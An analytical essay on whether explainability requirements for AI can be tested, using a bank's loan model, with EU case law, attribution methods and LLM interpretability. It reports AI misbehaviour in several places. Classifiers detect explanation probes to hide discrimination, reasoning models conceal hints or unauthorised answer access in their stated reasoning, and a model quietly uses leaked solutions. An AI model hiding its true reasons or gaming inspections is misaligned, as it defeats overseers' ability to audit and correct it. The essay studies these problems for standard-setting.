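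On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's personal data to arrive at the credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It reasoned that people need the explanation to exercise their GDPR rights to express their point of view and contest the decision.

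Under the judgment, a company's explanation fails if it consists of source code, describes the scoring in general terms without reference to the customer's own data, or describes principles other than those the company applied. The bank's letter about the 40 percent rule is an acceptable explanation under TS 6254, but a court following *Dun & Bradstreet* could well find that it breaks EU law on the last of these grounds. An organisation that treats the ISO/IEC definition as a guide to compliance could therefore break the law.

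Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. This matters for enforcement because an official can examine information that is withheld from the customer. The Court did not describe how the official should check that the disclosed logic is what the system actually used.

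The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), widened it by treating a credit agency's score as such a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer really weighs the case herself, the applicant has to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which is worded more vaguely.

### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

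*Dun & Bradstreet* supports premise 2 as a reading of EU data protection law. More generally, though, there is a reasonable case that some sensible explainability requirements need not demand faithfulness.

Public institutions rely largely on justifications. An appeal court reads the trial judge's written reasons and decides whether they support the result, without investigating what the judge was thinking. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have upheld an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, so if those grounds fail, the agency cannot defend the decision with better ones. A standard could bind the bank in the same way. If the applicant showed that her repayments were really 35 percent of her income, the refusal would no longer stand and the bank would have to decide again. The letter would then matter to her whether or not it described how the model worked.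 An inspector could enforce such a clause by checking that the stated reasons were true and lawful, and that the bank had reopened the cases in which they were not.

An explanation could also be judged by its usefulness to the person affected. A loan applicant probably cares more about getting the loan than about how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, argues that telling her the smallest change that would have produced a different decision serves her without explaining the model's internal logic. It may also be unfair to the makers of AI systems to expect better explanations from their systems than from people. Phillips and colleagues compared AI systems with human experts and found that people's explanations of their own judgments are often unreliable. For example, it is not unusual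 for a loan officer to refuse someone on a hunch and then find a respectable reason in the file.

A stated justification can be a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered the government's plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, and a court that looked only at that justification would have accepted it as lawful and sufficient. But the documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a reason afterwards. The Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back.

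A loan model can produce the same situation without anyone intending it. Suppose it marks down applicants from one neighbourhood, and the bank's refusal letters cite their debts. Every letter may be accurate about the debts and sufficient under the handbook. If an applicant pays off her debts and applies again, the bank refuses her again and gives another valid reason. The binding clause would help her only if she could eliminate every reason the bank could find, and it would not reveal that the bank was approving people with the same debts from another neighbourhood.

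An explanation must also be at least partly true to be useful. "Reduce your debts by 5,000 euros" is useful advice only if the model would then approve the loan, or if the bank promises to honour the letter regardless. Otherwise, the applicant could follow a clear, encouraging letter and still be refused. A comprehension test would not detect this problem, and the annex to TS 6254 lists excessive persuasion among its concerns.

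Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of claim. "The model would have approved you with 5,000 euros less debt" is a counterfactual claim about the model's inputs and outputs. An inspector can check whether it is true by running the model again, without knowing anything about its internal computations. "The model combined your debts with your change of address in the following way" is a claim about those computations and is much harder to check. Wachter and colleagues left out claims about internal computations, but they still meant the counterfactuals given to people to be true.

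How deep an explanation must go depends on who wants it and why. Nannini and colleagues report, from research on users, that a person subject to a decision may need grounds for contesting it and a way to get a better result, a developer needs to find faults, and an auditor needs to judge whether a model is ready for use. For the loan model, the aims and checks might correspond as follows.

| Aim | Account that serves it | What an inspector could check |
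|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the file | The data about the applicant that counted against her | Whether the model received those data |
| Getting a loan next time | A change that would be enough for approval | Whether the model approves after the change, or the bank honours the letter |
| Disputing the bank's policy | A justification that binds the bank | Whether the bank applies the same reason to similar applicants |
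| Finding discrimination | A rationale that includes factors the letter left out | Whether changing unnamed factors alters the result, and how refusals differ between groups |
| Repairing the model | A rationale in terms of internal computations | Whether altering the part held responsible has the predicted effect |

Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Only the aim in the last row requires a faithful account of what happened inside the model. Disputing the policy requires no faithfulness, provided the bank is bound by what it writes, and the aims in between require explanations that are true of how the model responds to its inputs. The sceptic can adopt a weaker premise, that a test must check whether the explanation is true of the system in the respect that matters for its purpose. But the sceptic then needs a stronger premise 3, that even claims about inputs and outputs resist testing, which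 is far from obvious for a model with a fixed list of inputs.

If a clause says only "Outputs shall be explainable", under the definition in TS 6254, the supplier can choose a justification and the inspector cannot tell which row applies. A committee can leave much less room for choice by requiring the supplier to state a change sufficient for approval and to show that the model responds to it. That requirement would do little for an applicant who suspects that the bank refused her because of where she lives, so the committee would have to write a separate clause to cover her case.

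## Testing explanations of scoring and classification models

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that no adequate test of an explanation exists for the models in use. The stronger form of this premise must cover claims about both how a model responds to its inputs and what it computes internally. The premise is hardest to defend for scoring and classification models. A credit model takes a fixed list of inputs and little computing to rerun, and researchers have been building and criticising methods of explaining such models for about a decade. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a model after it has been trained.

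### How the methods work

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. A program finds one by altering inputs in the applicant's file and rerunning the model until a refusal becomes an approval. Strictly defined, the explanation is the smallest such change. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that practical programs search by rules of thumb. The change they return therefore works but may not be the smallest. An inspector can confirm that a change works by running the model once, but to confirm that it is the smallest, she would have to rule out every smaller change.

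Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. LIME, one of the two best-known methods, does this in four steps:

1. It creates many artificial applicants by making random changes to the real applicant's file.
2. It runs the model on all of them.
3. It gives more weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble the real one.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum in which each input has one coefficient, and reports the coefficients.

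In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an artificial applicant, π(x′) is that applicant's similarity to the real one, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs in the formula. The coefficients describe the model near one applicant, and they may be quite wrong for somebody else.

Shapley values, the other well-known method, come from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the team and the score is the winnings. Imagine revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time, in a random order, and noting how far each one moves the expected score. An input's Shapley value is the average of its movements over all possible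 orders:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input j. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing the score that has a certain set of attractive properties, including that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

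That uniqueness result is a reason to use Shapley values in a standard, but the formula does not specify how to fill in missing inputs. The program has to fill them in to compute v(S), because the model cannot run on an incomplete application.

### One applicant, two sets of Shapley values

Suppose the loan score equals income, measured on a scale with an average of 0. The bank also holds a postcode index that always equals income in its data, but the score's formula doesn't use it. An applicant has 10 on both, so her score is 10.

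A missing input can be drawn from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's known inputs (independent filling), or only from people who share those inputs (correlated filling). Everyone with a postcode index of 10 has an income of 10, so for an applicant with that index, correlated filling sets a missing income to 10.

| Known inputs | Expected score, independent filling | Expected score, correlated filling |
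|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it moves the score from 0 to 10 and postcode then adds nothing, however the program fills in missing values. If postcode comes first, it adds nothing under independent filling and income then adds 10, but under correlated filling postcode adds 10 and income then adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives income 10 and postcode 0 under independent filling, but 5 each under correlated filling.

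A standard that said only "use Shapley values" would therefore leave open whether postcode counted at all. Two laboratories could follow it honestly and report different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two kinds of filling agree only when the inputs are statistically independent of each other. The inputs on a loan application are almost never independent.

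Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Independent filling shows which inputs the formula uses, and this formula ignores postcode. Correlated filling shows what someone could learn about the score from each input. It also gives 5 and 5 for a model that uses only the postcode index, because that model gives every real applicant the same score as the income model.

Independent filling distinguishes the two models, but only by running them on people with an income of 10 and a postcode index of −3, who do not exist. A supplier could exploit this by rewriting the formula as twice the postcode index minus income. Every real applicant would keep the same score, but the reported values would become 20 for postcode and −10 for income. Günther and colleagues proved more generally, for a class of simple models, that when two inputs are always equal, Shapley values with independent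 filling give no information about how the model treats real people beyond the prediction itself.

### Experiments and impossibility results

Doubts about attribution began with image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered in a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left. A map that explained the trained network should have changed substantially, but the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their examples and did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the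 output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against the methods that failed the randomisation test by reporting that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on specially made images of two objects, where it highlighted the object that determined the label. A committee could still require a randomisation test, but it would also have to specify the task. Passing would be a low bar, because it would show only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

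Methods that pass such checks can still contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, reported that 84 percent of the practitioners they interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers had no measure for deciding which explanation to trust, and called for one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. But agreement does not show that the explanations are correct, because two methods can both cite an applicant's debts and both miss that her change of address also affected the model's decision.

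The most damaging result for attribution is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the gap between the score and the average. It is linear if, in a model that is a sum of separate terms, each input's share depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks, both have these properties.

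Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, and she has only the attribution to go on. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any rule for inferring the answer from the attribution does no better than guessing. For any attribution, they can construct two models that both produce it, one in which the score rises with income near her current income and one in which it falls. A large positive share for income therefore doesn't imply that more income would help.

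The theorem applies to flexible models such as neural networks, not to plain scorecards. Real networks might also behave better than the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets, including one on credit approvals, and three image data sets. They established the right answers by changing one input at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

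The researchers in these experiments found the correct answers by running the model itself, and testers can do the same. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a model with ten inputs and a known limit on how steeply its output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5 percent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent. The check raises no false alarms and catches over 90 percent of the sensitive cases. Running a credit model 20,000 times takes little computing.

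Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these results and shown their limits. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some behaviour of the model on other people's files that the prediction alone did not rule out. They tested this definition on decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can use for one applicant. They proved that Shapley values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, however many explanations the recipient collects, but informative for trees with a known maximum depth.

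Similarly, a counterfactual is always informative if it gives the smallest change that would alter the decision, because any smaller change would then leave the decision as it was. If the change given may not be the smallest, the counterfactual is uninformative for deep decision trees. For example, if a bank tells applicants that 5,000 euros less debt would have led to approval, most would assume that 5,500 euros less would too, but a deep tree could approve at 5,000 and refuse at 5,500.

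These theorems apply to a person who has only the explanation. An inspector who can run the model can try 5,500 and see the result. The theorems are therefore a much bigger problem for an applicant relying on her letter than for enforcement.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit and checked the proof by computer. When some inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of inputs by importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 retrainings on the same data, each can rank first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Averaging the results of at least 25 retrained models nearly eliminates the reversals but produces ties between inputs it cannot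 separate.

This result concerns how much each factor matters across all applicants. A refused applicant faces one fixed model, which treats her file the same way each time. The instability matters more for documentation, because if a standard required suppliers to declare their model's most important factors, an accurate declaration could become false after the next routine update.

### When the explainer has something to hide

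*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a dishonest supplier could mislead an inspector. It describes classifiers, built using data on criminal justice and credit, that discriminated purely by race or gender, yet whose explanations pointed to harmless inputs. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial people who don't look like real ones, so the classifiers could recognise the probes and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesels behaved differently during emissions tests. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. As with the cars, an inspector can make the test harder to recognise, in this case by using real files and varying them only in ways that produce plausible applicants.

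A supplier may not need to cheat to mislead an applicant. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that no uniquely correct post-hoc explanation exists, so a supplier whose interests conflict with the applicant's can pick whichever defensible explanation is hardest to contest. In the income and postcode example, a bank whose model used only the postcode index could choose correlated filling and report that postcode contributed 5 points out of 10. The calculation would be correct and the method published, but the applicant would be unable to show that the score depended entirely on postcode.

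I think this is the strongest argument against letting suppliers choose their own explanation method. It's a weaker argument against post-hoc explanation itself, because suppliers lose much of that freedom if somebody else chooses the method.

### Why no faithfulness score has become the reference

If researchers could measure faithfulness, a standard could let suppliers choose the explanation method and require a test of the result. But *DeepFaith* (2025) notes that explanations have no ground truth to compare them with, so researchers have used several substitutes.

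Deletion tests measure how a model's score changes when inputs are removed. If the inputs named in an explanation mattered, removing them should change the score a lot, and keeping only them should preserve it. These two tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives 4 penalty points to anyone with a short credit history, high debts or both, and 3 points for a recent move. An applicant with all three problems has 7 points. One letter explaining her score names her credit history, and another names her move. Removing the move lowers her score by 3 points, but removing her credit history changes nothing because her debts still trigger the 4 points, so the first test favors the letter naming the move. Keeping only her credit history preserves 4 points and keeping only the move preserves 3, so the second test favors the letter naming her credit history.

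Replacing the credit history with a good one leaves the penalty at 7, because the debts still trigger the 4 points. Replacing the move lowers it to 4, so the letter that names the move is better by this measure. A second measure is to keep only the named problem and clear the other two. The credit history alone produces 4 of the 7 points and the move alone produces 3, so the letter that names the credit history is better by the second measure.

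*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that this kind of reversal can occur between any two of three well-known measures. Two of them correspond to the tests just described. The third, infidelity, uses an attribution to predict how the score will move when the inputs change, and measures the squared error of that prediction. Deleting an input also requires a replacement value, so the tester must again choose between kinds of filling. Some researchers avoid unnatural inputs by retraining the model without the deleted inputs, but then they are testing a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

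Surrogate fidelity measures how closely a simple stand-in, such as LIME's formula, agrees with the model when a tester runs both on the same files. TS 6254 calls this "behavioural accuracy". It has the same weakness as the 40 percent rule, because a stand-in can predict the model's decisions without reaching them in the same way. The result also depends on which files the tester uses. If the files are similar enough, a linear formula will closely match almost any smooth model.

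The remaining substitute is a synthetic model whose rule the tester wrote, so she knows the right answer in advance. This comes closest to the blood samples that laboratories use to check medical tests. It can expose a bad method, but a method that succeeds on a small artificial model may still fail on the bank's model. Knowing the rule also doesn't always settle the answer, since the income model is a single line and still has two sets of Shapley values.

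Shanklin and colleagues convincingly explain why the field hasn't settled on one score. They expressed eight published measures in a common form and found that they are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means. A list of reasons may mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. An attribution may be a forecast, a ranking or a way of picking the top few inputs. Calling an explanation "faithful" means that it is true of the model, but doesn't specify which interpretation is meant.

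If they are right, researchers will not discover the correct score, because part of what is missing is a decision about purpose. This weakens premise 4, the claim that standards bodies cannot supply what science lacks, because committees make such decisions all the time. Nobody has yet made this one for the AI Act. Pavlidis (2024) called the lack of an agreed objective evaluation a major obstacle in *Unlocking the Black Box* and argued that the EU still has to specify which explanation methods count.

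### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. For tabular data, the main options are short decision trees, scorecards and additive models. An additive model uses a separate curve to convert each input into a number, then adds the numbers to get the score.

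An inspector of an additive model can print its curves and see everything the model does. She can also check an attribution exactly because, as Günther and colleagues note, an input's Shapley value under independent filling is the applicant's value on that input's curve minus the curve's average. Both checks require the supplier to disclose the curves. On their own, Shapley values are uninformative even for an additive model if its curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

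Suppliers object that readable models are less accurate. Pavlidis describes an inherent trade-off between transparency and performance, and Lundberg and Lee also assumed one, but neither measured it. The loss of accuracy may vary between banks' data, and even a small loss can be expensive across a large loan book. A standard could therefore require a supplier who claims that only a black box is accurate enough to build a readable model on the same data and report the difference in accuracy.

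An additive model is readable in principle, but one with 300 curves is too large to read in practice. An inspector can see that a model uses income and ignores postcode without knowing whether income is a proxy for neighbourhood. Readable models are also hard to build for data other than tables, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts it for text.

Formal explanations offer a guarantee without requiring a readable model. A solver, a program that searches for proofs, shows that certain facts in the file are enough for a refusal whatever the other facts are. Günther and colleagues proved that a rule with no exceptions is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth, while a rule that holds in, say, 99 percent of cases is not.

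Proving that a given set of facts was enough to determine a decision gets harder as models grow. A single tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 end points, and a program can check all of them. A model that adds up 100 trees with eight end points each has up to 8 to the power of 100 combinations. Many of these contradict each other, and a good solver can skip large groups at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially. For neural networks, early results in 2019 covered a single hidden layer of about twenty neurons. Methods have improved since, but a guarantee is realistic mainly for the smaller models in use. The proof may also need most of the applicant's file, and a letter listing 17 facts would not explain the decision well.

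### Fixing one method in the standard

A committee could also end the argument over methods by choosing one. It would have to specify how to fill in missing inputs, which reference to compare the applicant with, and how closely two calculations must agree. These choices matter in the United States, where lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation of the law requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it prescribes no single method for choosing them.

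Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one such method, which Shanklin and colleagues examined in detail. It groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among these factors. The letter names the factors with the largest shares. The Wells Fargo researchers' example used a strong applicant as the reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score, because the letter should show where the applicant fell short of approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

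Their second objection is harder to fix. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each of its two causes, so a letter giving the top two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

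Ranking factors by their individual effects would work in this case but fail in others. When either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing only one doesn't remove it, so the ranking would show no effect for either. A committee that requires a particular method has to accept that the method will lead to bad advice in some cases.

It also has to keep the calculation manageable. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, which in practice means that the work can double with each added input. Twelve factors require 4,096 combinations, while thirty require more than a billion. Larger models need sampling, and sampling makes two honest calculations differ slightly. A workable clause might read:

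> The provider shall state Shapley values for at most twelve factors. These shall be calculated on the score before the cut-off is applied, relative to the average profile of applicants who scored 600 to 610. A recalculation shall agree with the stated values to within 2 points.

The clause is reproducible because two inspectors with the same model and reference data would reach the same verdict. It is relevant to a reader who wants to know how much each input contributes to the gap between an applicant and one who barely succeeded, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know what to fix. It also gives suppliers an incentive to build models that look good under this one calculation. Sarpong and Commey propose a milder approach, a ten-item checklist on which authors report the choices behind their attributions. In a standard, this would reveal a supplier's choice without restricting it.

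### Requirements an inspector could test now

The easiest requirement to test is that a stated change reverses the decision, which is the core of the third draft clause discussed earlier. The work of Günther and colleagues suggests improving it by requiring the approval to hold throughout a margin around the stated change, so that an applicant who pays off somewhat more than the amount in the letter doesn't lose the loan. An inspector would test this by running the model at many points within the margin. She could test a claim that the change is the smallest possible only on small or simple models.

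An inspector can also test a claim that the model makes no direct use of some input, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. She takes real files, changes only that input and checks whether the score changes. If the input has few possible values, she can try them all. If it is continuous, she needs a limit on how abruptly the score can change as the input varies, which the supplier would have to declare and support. When the input is closely tied to others, some of the altered files will describe unlikely people. The test detects only direct use, so a statistical audit of outcomes is needed to find out whether other inputs act as proxies for neighbourhood.

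An inspector can test attributions by checking the arithmetic once the standard or the supplier has fixed the method, the reference and the tolerance. If the supplier made those choices, she may only be confirming a number that the supplier selected because it was harmless. With additive models and short decision trees, she can also compare every stated reason with the model itself.

The stronger version of premise 3 is therefore false for models with a fixed list of inputs. A clause is still untestable if it demands "faithful" explanations or "the main reasons" without defining them, and the American duty to give principal reasons comes close to this. The counterfactual explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* is easier to check, because an inspector only has to run the model.

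## Testing explanations of large language models

An inspector can rerun a large language model too, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the application form, the applicant's bank statements and a year of her emails to the bank, and looks up her employer online. It then recommends approval or refusal and drafts the letter.

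### Why the methods for scoring models carry over poorly

Feature attribution divides a score among a fixed list of inputs, but the assistant produces no score and has no fixed list of inputs. Its output is several paragraphs of text, so the inspector would first have to choose a number to divide, such as the probability that the recommendation begins with "Refuse". Its inputs are tokens, which are words and pieces of words. A file of 3,000 tokens would get 3,000 shares, and learning that the word "overdraft" received 0.4 percent of the score would hardly help the applicant. Many attribution methods also work by deleting inputs and measuring the effect, but deleting words from an email often leaves nonsense.

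Formal proofs are hard to obtain even for small networks and infeasible for one with billions of parameters. The assistant's behaviour also depends on material outside the applicant's file, including the bank's instructions, the web pages it finds that day and the tools it can use. Even with identical inputs, two runs can produce different recommendations, because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

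The counterfactual test still works in a statistical form. The inspector edits the bank statements so that the debts are 5,000 euros lower, saves the web results so that they can't change, and runs both versions of the file 100 times each. If refusals fall from 90 to 20, the debts affected the decision. She must check that her edit changed nothing else, but she doesn't need a theory of what happens inside the model.

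She has difficulty knowing what to edit. She can try every input to a scoring model that has twenty, but a year of emails contains far more possible influences than she could test, such as spelling mistakes, a curt tone or a passing mention of a church. She will test only the ones that occur to her. With a true explanation, she would know where to look. She could get one from the text the model writes or from the computation inside the network.

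### The hint experiment

Since late 2024, companies have released "reasoning models", which write out a long working text, the chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were faithful, the inspector could simply read it. Researchers test whether it is with a hint experiment:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
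3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

The researchers planted the hint, so they know one true reason for the new answer before they read the explanation.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. In one variant, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the next question too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

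Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated the experiment on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent. The texts that left out the hint were on average substantially longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

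Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to describe it more fully. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote long arguments that the wrong answer was right.

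### Results from 2026

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of nearly 36,000 hinted runs. In 10,276 of these, the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of those cases, but the answer users would see did so in only 28.6 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted a similar set of 10,506 cases by where the acknowledgement appeared.

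| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An applicant who saw only the answer would learn nothing about the hint in two-thirds of these cases, while an inspector with the reasoning text would miss it in about one in eight. Access to that text is therefore valuable, but several large companies now release only a summary of it.

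The figures come from different models, questions and judges, so the rise from 25 or 39 percent to 87.5 percent does not measure one year's progress. The judges, usually other language models, decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. When researchers reran the experiment on R1, a 2026 judge rated far more of the texts as faithful than an older judge did, and only the older judge's result was close to Anthropic's published figure.

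Not all recent models do well either. In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (July 2026), Dhoot tested 11 models and measured how often each one followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for two open-weight models and 38 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most.

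Dhoot also tried hints that take some work to use. One such hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. Models seldom followed these hints much more often than chance, and when they did, they generally wrote out the calculation. This replicates a finding by Emmons and colleagues that reasoning text is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Those tasks vary by model. Most of the models had to write out multi-digit multiplications, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do them without writing anything down.

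This is encouraging for people who worry that an AI system might plan elaborate sabotage, but much less so for the refused applicant. A model can mark her down for her neighbourhood without any calculation, so her case resembles the simple hints, which models can follow without saying so.

Multiple-choice questions with planted notes are artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a later, more natural test. It used coding tasks in which the files already contained the solution, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time, but the sample was too small to distinguish its rate from those of several earlier Claude models. The test covers only the final message to the user, which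 is also what the bank's applicant receives.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Many parts of a network compute at once, so any account of the computation in sentences has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the texts that fail the hint test are faithful by other measures. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed more computation for their answers.

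An explanation can leave out a hint that affected the answer and still describe other things that affected it. A developer looking for a faulty step can use such an explanation, but an applicant who suspects discrimination can't, because the omitted factor may be the one she needs to know about.

The other measures also have problems. One, from Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, removes the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wrote the text to fit an answer it would have given anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argued that this measure largely tracks a model's accuracy. A capable model answers an easy question correctly with or without the reasoning text, so it scores as unfaithful.

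### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's computation directly instead of relying on the model's own account of it. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list over many layers before producing the next token. A single position in the list, called a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

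A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and save the activations from one layer.
2. The autoencoder converts each saved list x into a much longer list f, whose entries are called features, and then rebuilds x from f.
3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|, where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.
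4. For each feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and gives it a label, such as "Texas" or "late payment".

Feature labels are guesses based on examples. A feature labelled "late payment" may also respond to late trains, and nobody will notice unless the examples include late trains.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially in unfamiliar kinds of request. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted directly to the model's activations with labelled examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

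To test an explanation method, researchers can build a small network around a program they wrote, or choose a task whose intermediate steps they know, and check whether the method finds those steps. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* of 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating the known variables. Methods that start from a hypothesis about the variable did better. Such methods are more useful to an inspector with a specific suspicion than to one who does not know what to look for.

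### Circuit tracing

Knowing which features are active does not show how they produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way of connecting them:

1. They train a set of features to imitate the blocks of the network that process information at each token.
2. For one prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute gives exactly the original's output.
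3. They draw a graph in which every active feature is a point and every arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another.
4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen some features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

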